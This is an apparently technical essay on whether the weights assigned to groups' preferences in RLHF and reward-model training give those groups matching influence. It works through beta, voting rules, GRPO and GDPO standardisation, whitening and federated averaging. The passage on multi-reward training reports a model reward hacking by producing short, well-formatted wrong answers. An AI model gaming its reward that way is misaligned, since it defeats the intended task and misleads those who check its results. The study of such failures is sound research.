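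Gârbacea's best argument is that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. If each user can choose short or long answers, the developer doesn't need weights to decide between them. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text, Gârbacea reports that personalised models outperform ordinary ones by 15 to 30%. A developer can limit costs by storing each user's preferences in a small add-on to a shared model, and existing systems can serve thousands of these add-ons from one graphics processor.

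The argument works when an answer affects only the person who asked. Gârbacea accepts that style, tone and length can vary between users, but she holds that factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties must be the same for everyone. A personalised model that helps one user harass another also affects the second user. She also wants safeguards for value-laden topics, because models that always match their users' opinions could leave people with few facts in common.

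Groups therefore still need a way to decide the rules that apply to every version of the model, and their weights matter there as much as before. Some decisions also can't be divided between versions. In kidney allocation, one of the four areas that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, a donated kidney can go to only one patient, even if each group's version of the model would choose a different patient.

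## Does the trained model average its groups or let the heavier side win?

Voting-power indices suit a system in which the side with slightly more support gets everything. If a model blends its groups' preferences instead, a group with a weight of 0.02 shifts the model's behaviour slightly whenever the group's preferences change, so its weight is a good guide to its influence. A policy trained with RLHF can behave either way, depending largely on the optimisation strength β.

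### One prompt and two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses that are equally likely under the base policy, and each group scores its favourite one point above the other. Let sᵢ be 1 if group i favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second. The weighted rewards of the two responses then differ by Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ. By the closed form for the optimal policy, the first response has probability

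P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ)).

A group's influence is how far P moves when the group reverses its preference, averaged over every combination of the other groups' preferences. At β = 1, if A and B both favour the first response, C's reversal lowers the weighted sum from 1.00 to 0.96 and P from 0.731 to 0.723. If A and B disagree, the sum falls from 0.02 to −0.02 and P from 0.505 to 0.495. C's influence is therefore about 0.009, and the same calculation gives 0.227 for A.

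| β | Influence of A or B | Influence of C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.009 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

These figures are a derivation from the formula for the optimal policy, not measurements of a trained model.

When β is small, the curve for P is nearly straight, and a reversal by group i moves P by about β·wᵢ/2. Influence is then proportional to weight, so the influence ratio of 25 is close to the weight ratio of 24.5. When β is very large, P is almost 1 if the weighted sum is positive and almost 0 if it is negative. The policy then follows a weighted majority vote, and each group's influence approaches its Banzhaf measure, one half for all three.

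The groups reach this limit at different speeds. P climbs from 12% to 88% as the weighted sum goes from −2/β to 2/β. At β = 10 this range is −0.2 to 0.2, so A, with a weight of 0.49, can move P from 12% to 88%, while C barely moves it. At β = 100 the range is −0.02 to 0.02, narrow enough for C to do the same alone. C's influence also comes to depend on whether A and B agree. It is about 0.01 in either case at β = 1, but at β = 100 it is 0.76 when they disagree and zero when they agree.

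A base policy that prefers one response has the same effect as an extra voter who never changes sides. That voter's weight is the logarithm of the base policy's odds, divided by β. If the base policy gives the second response 90% of the time and β = 100, the weight is log(9)/100, or 0.022, slightly more than C's. C's influence then falls from 0.38 to 0.22, while A's and B's stay at 0.50.

All this assumes that the developer weights the groups' rewards. If the weights apply to the data instead, let W be the combined weight of the groups that favour the first response, and suppose each group's members all agree. Bradley–Terry training sets the reward gap at log(W/(1 − W)), and the policy becomes

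P = W^β / (W^β + (1 − W)^β).

At β = 1, P = W, so each group's influence equals its weight exactly, whatever the others want. At β = 10, A's influence is 0.50 and C's is 0.10, and at β = 100 they are 0.50 and 0.48. Data weighting becomes majority rule at about half the β that reward weighting does, because near an even split it produces a reward gap twice as large.

### Thresholds before and after training

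Even with a low β, other steps can let the heavier side win, such as labelling by majority vote. Halpern and colleagues note that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to majority labels ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many other responses each one beats in a majority vote. A 51–49 win counts as much as a 99–1 win. With majority labels, C decides every label on which A and B disagree, and lowering β afterwards can't undo this.

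The developer can introduce another threshold after training, when choosing how to use the policy. At β = 1, when A and B disagree and C favours the first response, the policy gives that response 50.5% of the time. If the developer always returns the more probable response, users see it every time, and C's influence rises from 0.009 to one half. Generating several responses and returning the one with the highest reward has a similar effect. With ten samples from an evenly split policy, users see the lower-scoring response only if it comes up all ten times, which happens about once in a thousand.

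Developers can also change the training loss. According to *Differential Voting* (2026), the choice of loss implicitly fixes the voting rule. The paper studies losses meant to approach the Copeland rule, or the Kemeny rule (which picks the ranking that conflicts with the fewest pairwise votes), as a smoothing parameter shrinks to zero. A developer can therefore choose a loss that builds majority rule into the reward model, or one that avoids it.

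### Combining numbers by mean or median

Groups sometimes supply numbers, such as a score for a response or a preferred answer length. A weighted mean of these numbers always gives each group influence equal to its weight wᵢ, since changing the group's number by one unit changes the mean by wᵢ. A weighted median, the point with half the weight on either side, behaves more like a vote.

Suppose A and B each hold 49% of the weight and C holds 2%. On a ten-point scale, A wants a caution level of 2, B wants 8 and C wants 3. The weighted mean is 4.96 and the weighted median is 3. If C wants 7 instead, the mean rises to 5.04 and the median rises to 7. Any two of the three groups hold more than half the weight, so the median is always the middle number, whichever group chose it. If the groups' wishes are independent and equally varied, C sets the median a third of the time.

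*Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces*, a 2013 paper on power indices for numerical decisions, includes the weighted median among its rules. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, work out what happens when there are many groups. They assume that each group's position is random and that all the positions have the same median M. As the number of groups grows, the chance that group i's position is the weighted median becomes proportional to

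wᵢ · fᵢ(M),

where fᵢ(M) is the probability density of the group's position at M. A group sets the outcome only when its position falls near the middle, where the weights of the other groups balance. If two groups have the same weight but one's position varies half as widely, that group has about twice the chance.

This also leads to the square-root law. Suppose each group's position is the median of its members' positions, and all members' positions are independent draws from one distribution. For a group with n members, the spread of the group's position is then proportional to 1/√n, so its probability density at the middle of the distribution grows with √n. If the group's weight is also proportional to √n, its chance of setting the outcome is proportional to n. Each member has a 1/n chance of being the group's median, so everyone has the same influence.

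The result changes if members of a group tend to share views that other groups don't. Large groups' positions then vary about as widely as small groups' do, and Kurz and colleagues find that weights should be roughly proportional to population, or, more accurately, that the Shapley–Shubik index should be. A developer who uses medians would therefore need to know whether people disagree more within groups or between them. With a mean, the relation between a group's weight and its influence doesn't depend on this.

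### Why reward models follow the Borda count

With more than two responses, the reward model has to combine many comparisons into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that idealised Bradley–Terry training produces the Borda ranking when people disagree for reasons the model can't see. A response's Borda score is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another response:

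Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′).

By the theorem, r(y) > r(z) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(z), assuming unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from the possible responses, and a reward model that can give every response any score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If the model predicts that a response wins less often than it really does, raising its score reduces the loss. If the model predicts too many wins, lowering the score does. At the best fit, therefore, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

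average over y′ of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)])) = Borda(y).

The left-hand side rises with r(y) in the same way for every response, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. The identity already appears in the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on calculating tournament results.

A Borda score averages the groups. The overall score is Σᵢ wᵢ · Bordaᵢ(y), where Bordaᵢ(y) is the win rate of response y within group i, so a change in one group's win rate changes the score in proportion to that group's weight. The averaging is lost only if a very high β then gives all the probability to the top-ranked response.

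*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Each majority is then just one evaluator's choice, so the Borda and Copeland rules count the same wins. If C's members supply a random 2% of the labels, C decides about 2% of the comparisons, far fewer than it would under majority labelling by group.

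Real reward models also have to score responses they have never seen, using a limited set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. So even a group with all the weight may not get the ranking it prefers.

### Minorities with strong preferences

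Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information adds ten points of utility for 20% of users and subtracts one point for the other 80%. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 points. But an answer that includes it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 points lower (the natural logarithm of 4).

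The reason is that the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among the possible responses. A student who can't afford college without the grant counts for no more than one who ranks the information first out of mild curiosity. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this has an advantage, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda and average-utility rankings agree if the hidden differences between people affect every response in the same random way, which isn't true of disagreement about grants.

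A strong preference can still count for more if there are other responses to compare. Suppose there are ten responses. The 20% rank the one with grant information first and a version without it last, while the 80% rank the version without it fifth and the one with it sixth. The grant response beats an average of 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 others, and the other version beats 0.8 × 5 = 4. The grant response now scores higher, although 80% of people still prefer the other version.

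A minority's influence depends on which responses the developer generates. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, which can change the scores of unrelated responses. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but the developer must then choose how to measure similarity, and that choice can also affect the ranking.

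Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, so the two sets of labels are like two groups of equal weight. The researchers then tested how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving.

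| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored between the other two on both tests, which looks like averaging, but it wasn't halfway on both. On helpfulness, it kept most of the accuracy of the model trained on helpfulness alone, perhaps because the harmlessness labels rarely conflicted with helpfulness on ordinary questions.

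They also trained models to predict a range of scores for each response, then judged responses by the bottom 1% of the range. With one such model, the harmful response won on 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, and agreement about helpfulness was 66.2%. Scoring a response by its harshest likely judge is closer to the minimum rule than to an average, and it doesn't require recording which group each label came from.

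### Influence with three or more responses

In the two-response calculation, C became as influential as A once β was large enough, but this need not happen with more responses. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) extends the Banzhaf measure to any number of options. It assumes that every ranking is equally likely for every group, changes one group's ranking at random, and counts how often the winner changes. The result is rescaled so that a group with total control scores 1.

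Their example has groups with weights of 6, 5 and 3. With two options, any two groups can outvote the other, so all three have equal influence. With three options the rules differ. This table also applies their measure to A, B and C:

| Rule | Influence with weights 6, 5, 3 | Influence with weights 49, 49, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.68, 0.60, 0.36 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.29 |
| Copeland | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 |

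The Copeland rule counts only which option the majority prefers in each pair, so all the groups still have equal influence. Under the Borda rule, groups with weights of 6, 5 and 3 have influence close to proportional to their weights, even though the rule picks a single winner. C still has far more influence than its weight suggests, but less than half as much as A. It affects the result only when A's and B's rankings produce a tie for first place, which happens a third of the time.

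Even at very high β, heavier groups therefore keep an advantage if the reward model learns from individual judgments, but they can lose it if the model learns from majority labels.

### An experiment with majority votes and group ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of combining people's ratings. In the United States and Germany, 1,095 participants each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs. An uncensored language model had written the responses, so many were offensive. Each pair had about three raters, who disagreed about 85% of the time on average.

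The researchers used DPO to train seven models with between one and 14 billion parameters. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. These are the average changes in toxicity compared with the untrained models:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
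| Mean rating for each pair | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only pairs with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes suppress minority views. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the full set has about three times as many ratings as a set with one rating per pair. The set with full agreement is even smaller, with perhaps 15% of the pairs.

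The mean is a better comparison because, like the majority, it gives one rating per pair. It still reduced toxicity by 45% more than the majority did. But a mean doesn't preserve disagreement either, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same mean as two ratings of 3. The result is therefore clearer evidence for averaging over majority voting than for keeping disagreement. Reducing the five-point scale to two points, which is another kind of threshold, also weakened the effect, from −0.242 to −0.198.

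Ali and colleagues also trained models on one group's ratings at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. These effects are small, considering that one group's ratings entirely replaced the other's. Toxicity differed by 0.084 between models trained on all ratings and models trained on majority votes, more than twice the effect of switching from men's ratings to women's.

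The groups were also far from unanimous. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The calculations for A, B and C treat each group as having a single preference, which would have described these groups poorly.

The scores may also favour some groups. Conservative and Black participants tended to rate the responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, so the groups seem to have used different standards. If GPT-4o-mini rates responses more like liberal or White participants do, models trained on those participants' ratings will score higher even if every model learned equally well from its own group. Agreement with experts doesn't rule this out. A fairer test would have members of each group rate both the models trained on their own group's ratings and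 those trained on other groups' ratings.

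## Do the assigned weights survive training?

The calculations for A, B and C assumed that a group with a nominal weight of 0.02 also has an effective weight of 0.02. But training can change the weights, whether a developer applies them to the rewards, the parameter updates or the data.

### Scores with different spreads

As with the dean's staff ratings, scores that vary more count for more in a raw sum. Suppose one group has a weight of 0.7, and its scores for different responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1. Another group has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Multiplying weight by standard deviation gives 0.07 for the first group and 0.12 for the second, so the second group has 30% of the nominal weight but 63% of the effective weight.

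The known fix is to standardise each group's scores before weighting them, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both groups then have a standard deviation of 1, and the effective weights are 0.7 and 0.3 again. But standardising also erases real differences in how much people care. A group that is almost indifferent between the responses counts for as much, relative to its weight, as a group whose health depends on the choice.

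The order in which developers add and standardise rewards also matters. Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where the "group" is a set of responses the model writes to one prompt, not a set of people. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the set's average reward, divided by the set's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. With several rewards, developers usually add them first and then standardise the total, which leaves the imbalance of 0.07 to 0.12 in place.

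Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this order also loses information. If there are two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, and the first response earns neither reward, the second gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. If the rewards came from two groups, a response that pleased both would be reinforced no more strongly than a response that pleased only one. GDPO standardises each reward separately and then adds the results, so the advantage is 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for two.

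For a small group like C, the order can make a large difference on a single prompt. Suppose A and B each score all the responses to a prompt equally, and only C's scores vary. Standardising the total scales C's differences up to full size, so this prompt moves the policy about as much as one on which A and B have strong views. Under GDPO, C's contribution is still multiplied by its weight of 0.02.

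### Rewards that are easy to earn

Changing a weight may have very little effect, even when the rewards are standardised. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. The researchers kept the weight on the correctness reward at 1 and tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the length reward.

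Before training, 85.6% of the model's answers to problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, were too long. With equal weights, GDPO cut this to 0.2%. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 shifted the figure by only 1.3 percentage points, and lowering it to 0.5 shifted it by only 0.6. With GRPO, the corresponding shifts were 0.4 and 0.2 points. The share of overlong answers rose clearly only when the length weight fell to 0.25.

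Liu and colleagues conclude that the model tends to maximise the easiest reward whatever its weight. Weights determine how the model trades one reward against another. If it can earn nearly all of one reward while giving up little of the other, a small weight is enough to make it do so.

Accuracy can fall by much more than a few points. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave equal weights to accuracy, format and length when training a model on mathematics. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Correct answers then became so rare that training had few to reinforce.

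Liu and colleagues' repair is to pay the length reward only when the answer is also correct. These are the results on AIME:

| Length reward | Method | Correct answers | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

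The repair also made the weights work more as intended. As the length weight fell from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily. The drawback is that the repair leads to more overlong answers. The drawback would be harder to accept between groups of people, because one group's preferences would count only for responses that another group already liked. That priority could be reasonable for a safety requirement that everyone accepts, but not for groups that are meant to have equal standing.

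Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training, raising them for rewards that lag behind, vary a lot or stop improving. For a Qwen model with four billion parameters, average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 37.5% with fixed weights to 60.7% with adjusted ones, but compliance with the required format fell from 94.4% to 70.2%.

### Rewards that rarely vary

If a group gives every response to a prompt the same score, its reward has no effect on that prompt. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, work out in an October 2026 paper what this means for GDPO. On each prompt where a reward does vary, standardising makes its squared advantages add up to G − 1, where G is the number of responses. Over a batch of B prompts, the total is therefore

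E = B · π · (G − 1),

where π is the share of prompts on which the reward varies. A group whose scores vary on 10% of prompts supplies only a ninth as much signal, by this measure, as a group with the same weight whose scores vary on 90%.

A reward can be rare in this sense because responses almost never earn it or because they almost always do. If a response earns a yes-or-no reward with probability p, then

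π = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight responses per prompt, π is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 15% at p = 0.98. The length reward in mathematics training therefore starts as a strong signal and fades as the model learns to keep its answers short.

Zheng and colleagues' method, DARA, multiplies each reward's advantages by the square root of π_max/π, where π is how often that reward varies and π_max is the highest π of any reward. In the example with 10% and 90%, the multiplier for the 10% reward is 3. DARA uses the square root because the measure E squares the advantages. A cap of 5 limits the correction for rewards that very rarely vary.

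With DeepSeek-R1-7B, training reached 99% compliance with the length limit at step 50 under DARA and at step 142 under GDPO. At step 50, accuracy was lower under DARA (56.0%) than under GDPO (57.5%). A gentler version of DARA, which enlarges only positive advantages, reached 99% compliance at step 56 with 58.3% accuracy. On a smaller model, the cruder method of fixing the length weight at 5 gave 46.8% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the gentler version.

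These gains are mostly in speed, and a group with a small total signal can still have its full weight on the prompts where it has a preference. If C cares about one prompt in ten, its weight on those prompts is still 0.02. Whether C should get a larger say there depends on why its scores seldom vary. If C cares about only a few subjects, extra weight on them may fairly make up for having no effect on the rest. But if the model already pleases C on most prompts, the correction gives extra weight to the group that needs it least.

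### Groups that agree with each other

Correlation between groups raises a different problem. With standardised scores, the covariance between group k's scores and the weighted total is

w_k + Σ_{j≠k} w_j · ρ_jk,

where ρ_jk is the correlation between groups j and k. Suppose three groups have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only the last two are correlated, at 0.8. The first group's covariance with the total is 0.40. For each of the others it is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54, so the total follows the group with the largest weight least closely.

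As with the dean's ratings, the correlation doesn't change the effective weights, because an extra point from the second group still adds only 0.3 to the total. The second group is more satisfied because of the agreement, but it has no more influence. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, agree that correlation needs no correction if the weights apply to the rewards themselves. Their November 2026 study explores another reading, in which the weights apply to what remains after removing the overlap.

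Their method, called whitening, converts the standardised rewards into uncorrelated components and applies the weights to those components. Each component is as close as possible to one of the original rewards. In the example, this lowers the second and third groups' weights from 0.3 to about 0.22 each (0.3 divided by the square root of 1.8), while the first group keeps 0.4. The correlated pair's share of the total weight falls from 60% to 53%.

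This can make sense for automatic checks, because two checks that measure the same thing count it twice, but it usually doesn't make sense for groups of people. If the pair represents 60% of the population, its agreement means that many people want the same thing, and a weighted sum is supposed to count them all.

Whitening can even turn a positive weight negative. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, and a correlation of ρ, the new weight on the lighter reward is

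½ · [(a + b)/√(1 + ρ) − (a − b)/√(1 − ρ)].

Training works against the smaller group when ρ > 2ab/(a² + b²), where a and b are the two groups' weights and ρ is the correlation between their tastes. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the threshold is a correlation of 0.72. For weights of 0.49 and 0.02, it is only 0.08, so training would work against a small group whose tastes slightly resemble a large group's. With equal weights, training never works against either group, because the threshold is 1 and a correlation can't exceed 1.

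Olaleye and colleagues saw a reversal when they trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with weights of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The model earned the format reward only when its answer was correct, so the two rewards correlated at about 0.98 early in training, far above the threshold of 0.55.

In a task that involved calling software tools, whitening three rewards raised the average training reward from 1.089 to 1.130. Accuracy on new prompts did not improve (0.438, against 0.446 for GDPO), and with four rewards it was about 0.03 lower. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend whitening to improve accuracy, and they advise merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them unwhitened. If the rewards belong to two groups of people, merging them leaves neither group with a separate voice where they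 disagree.

### Objectives and groups of people

All these experiments weight objectives such as accuracy, format and length, not groups of people. The formulas for spread, rarity and correlation also apply to groups if each group has its own reward function and the developer combines the rewards in the same way.

Whether the finding about easy rewards carries over depends more on what the groups want. It should carry over if one group's wishes are easy to learn and largely compatible with the other's, as when one group wants short answers and the other wants correct ones. If one group wants short answers and the other wants long ones, neither reward is easier to earn, because changing the length to suit one group makes the answers worse for the other, so the weights matter much more.

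Groups' rewards also tend to come from reward models, which score almost any two responses slightly differently. These rewards therefore almost always give some signal, but standardising them can turn meaningless differences into a full-strength signal. Olaleye and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their tool-calling runs, where length scores for acceptable answers varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76, and GDPO stretched them to the same spread as any other reward.

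### Groups that take more training steps

When groups train their own copies of a model and a server averages them, a group's effective weight depends on how many training steps the group takes between averages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) analysed this for federated learning in general in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*.

A model with a single parameter x shows why. Let group i's loss be ½(x − eᵢ)², so that eᵢ is the value that suits the group best. The slope of the loss is x − eᵢ, and τᵢ small steps of size η move the group's copy by about −η·τᵢ·(x − eᵢ). The server averages these movements with weights wᵢ, so the shared model stops changing when

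Σᵢ wᵢ · τᵢ · (x − eᵢ) = 0, which gives x = Σᵢ wᵢτᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢτᵢ.

The effective weight is therefore proportional to wᵢ·τᵢ, the nominal weight times the number of steps.

A group with more data takes more steps to go through it once. If the developer also weights groups by their data, the amount of data counts twice, so effective weights are proportional to its square. Two groups with 90% and 10% of the data then have effective weights of about 98.8% and 1.2%. In the example with A, B and C, C's effective weight falls from 2% to less than 0.1%. *PluralLLM* combines data-size weights with six local epochs per round, so it can have this distortion if groups with more data take more steps.

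FedNova corrects this by dividing each group's update by its number of steps before averaging. Wang and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with 16 participants who took between 16 and 408 steps per round. Changing only the weights raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.3%, and from 65.3% to 73.3% with a better local training method. The extra computation is negligible, but either the server must know how many steps each group took or the groups must do the division themselves.

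Other repairs cost more. The server can require the same number of steps from everyone, but fast groups then wait for the slowest. Another method, FedProx, pulls each copy back toward the shared model during local training, which makes effective weights proportional to

wᵢ · [1 − (1 − α)^τᵢ],

where α is the strength of the pull. With nominal weights of 90% and 10%, 90 and 10 steps, and α = 0.1, the effective weights are 93% and 7%. A stronger pull brings them closer to the nominal weights but slows training.

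### Equal steps with different losses

Dividing by the number of steps is exact only when the steps are very small. *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (Wang, November 2026) shows that groups can take the same number of ordinary-sized steps and still end up with the wrong effective weights. The cause is curvature, which measures how sharply a group's loss rises as the model moves away from the group's best point. A copy with a sharply curved loss gets close to its best point within a few steps and then hardly moves, while a copy with a flatter loss keeps moving.

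For a loss with curvature h, taking K steps of size η has the effect of multiplying the group's initial slope by

q(h) = [1 − (1 − ηh)^K] / h.

If two groups each have a nominal weight of 0.5, with curvatures of 1 and 20 and η = 0.05, the multiplier after one step is 0.05 for both. After ten steps, it is 0.40 for the first group and still 0.05 for the second, so their effective weights are 0.89 and 0.11. The second group loses weight even though its loss rises faster as the model moves away from that group's best point.

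Groups take local steps to reduce the number of times they must exchange updates with the server, and Wang calculates how much error this can cause. Let all curvatures lie between μ and L, and let χ be a number that is larger when the combined problem takes more rounds to solve. The smallest possible worst-case shift in the solution, per unit of disagreement between the groups, is

(L − μχ) / (2μL·√χ).

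For μ = 1 and L = 20, the formula and Wang's bound on the speed of training give these figures:

| Local training | χ | Worst-case shift | Rounds to get ten times closer to the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 20 | 0 | About 23 |
| Several steps | 5 | 0.17 | About 6 |
| Until each copy reaches its own best point | 1 | 0.48 | 1 |

The last column refers to the shifted solution, so the fastest method may quickly reach the wrong model. A developer can remove the shift by allowing only one local step per round, but this requires more communication. Methods such as SCAFFOLD instead preserve the intended solution by correcting the direction of each local step, but SCAFFOLD doubles the communication in each round.

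The formula assumes that each loss has a simple bowl shape and that every group takes part in every round. A language model's loss is much more complicated, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but can't predict its size in real training.

### Data weights that fade

Weights on data can lose their effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, heavier weights on dogs made the networks label more images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared.

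The weights had little lasting effect. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first figure uses majority votes over nine runs.

The Bradley–Terry loss shows how this could happen in a reward model. Let m be the amount by which the winner of a comparison outscores the loser, and let w be the weight on that comparison. Once m is large, the push to increase it further is about w · exp(−m). A's weight is 24.5 times C's, which has the same effect on this push as reducing m by 3.2 points (the natural logarithm of 24.5). This gives A's comparisons a considerable advantage at first, but the 3.2-point difference matters less as training continues and m grows for all comparisons.

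*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that if a linear model can fit every label, the weights change how fast it learns but not the boundary it eventually reaches. If the model can't fit every label, the weights still help determine the solution.

The weights' lasting effect therefore depends on whether the groups judge the same responses. If groups A and C give opposite answers about the same pair, no reward model can fit both, and the gap between the two responses' scores depends on the weights however long training lasts. If they judge different pairs, a large enough model can fit all their answers, and the weights may lose their effect. In many preference datasets, each person judges responses in their own conversations, so the groups judge different pairs.

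Developers usually stop training long before the effect of the weights fades. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the models with the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, compared with the usual three or four. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) gives a mathematical model of the early period when weights still affect very large networks. But *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones, so results from small models may overstate how well weights work.

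*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence about language models. It reports experiments on four models during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The researchers selected the examples predicted to most influence how often a model abstains from answering, then changed their weights. The effects were inconsistent, and stronger reweighting didn't reliably produce a larger effect. Rewriting the same examples worked better. These results show that weights can be unreliable in current models even before their effects have had time to fade, but the experiments weighted individual examples, not groups' comparisons.

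There is less evidence from preference training. Fading might explain why Sana and colleagues gained so little from weighting their raters. But their weighted model went through the data only about twice, and the benefit grew with model size, which doesn't fit that explanation. A better test would be to train reward models with several sets of group weights and check how they rank new responses after each pass.

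Until such tests exist, the safest course is to stop training early or change the data itself. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, and putting extra weight on that class did not undo it. Duplicating a small group's comparisons would not help, because it is mathematically the same as weighting them more heavily. Removing data is wasteful, though, because giving equal shares to groups with 90% and 10% of the comparisons would mean discarding eight ninths of the larger group's data. If training stops early, the model may not have learned everything useful in the data.

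L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also restored part of the weights' effect, while dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not. But with L2 regularisation, a group's influence depends on the size of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton know of no principled way to choose it. *Thumb on the Scale* describes another option, a loss that changes the margin by which the model must get each example right, but this also gives the developer more settings to choose.

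The theory suggests that a simpler remedy is for disagreeing groups to judge the same pairs. The weights on those disagreements then can't fade, but the developer gets fewer distinct pairs for the same money. If three groups each judge every pair, 9,000 judgments cover only 3,000 pairs.

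## New York counties and the legal demand that power match population

Since 1967, New York counties that weight their legislators' votes have had to choose the weights by calculating voting power. The state's highest court imposed this rule after Banzhaf showed that some legislators' votes could never change a result.

Many of these counties have a board of supervisors on which each town has a seat, and supervisors from larger towns cast more votes. Nassau County, on Long Island, began weighting votes in 1917. In 1958, according to a Macmillan textbook, its six supervisors had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needed 16 of the 30 to pass.

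- Any two of the three largest members had at least 9 + 7 = 16 votes, enough to pass a proposal.
- Any one of them, together with all three smaller members, had at most 9 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 14 votes, which was too few.

The three smaller members were therefore dummies, even though one of them had a tenth of the votes.

Banzhaf criticised the Nassau board in his 1965 article *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*. The weights had changed by then, but the problem had worsened. Course notes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham list the 1964 votes as 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, with 58 of 115 needed. Any two of the three largest members had at least 59 votes, while any one of them with all the smaller members had at most 56. The town of North Hempstead therefore had no power, even though it held 21 votes, or 18% of the total.

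### A state court asks for computer analyses

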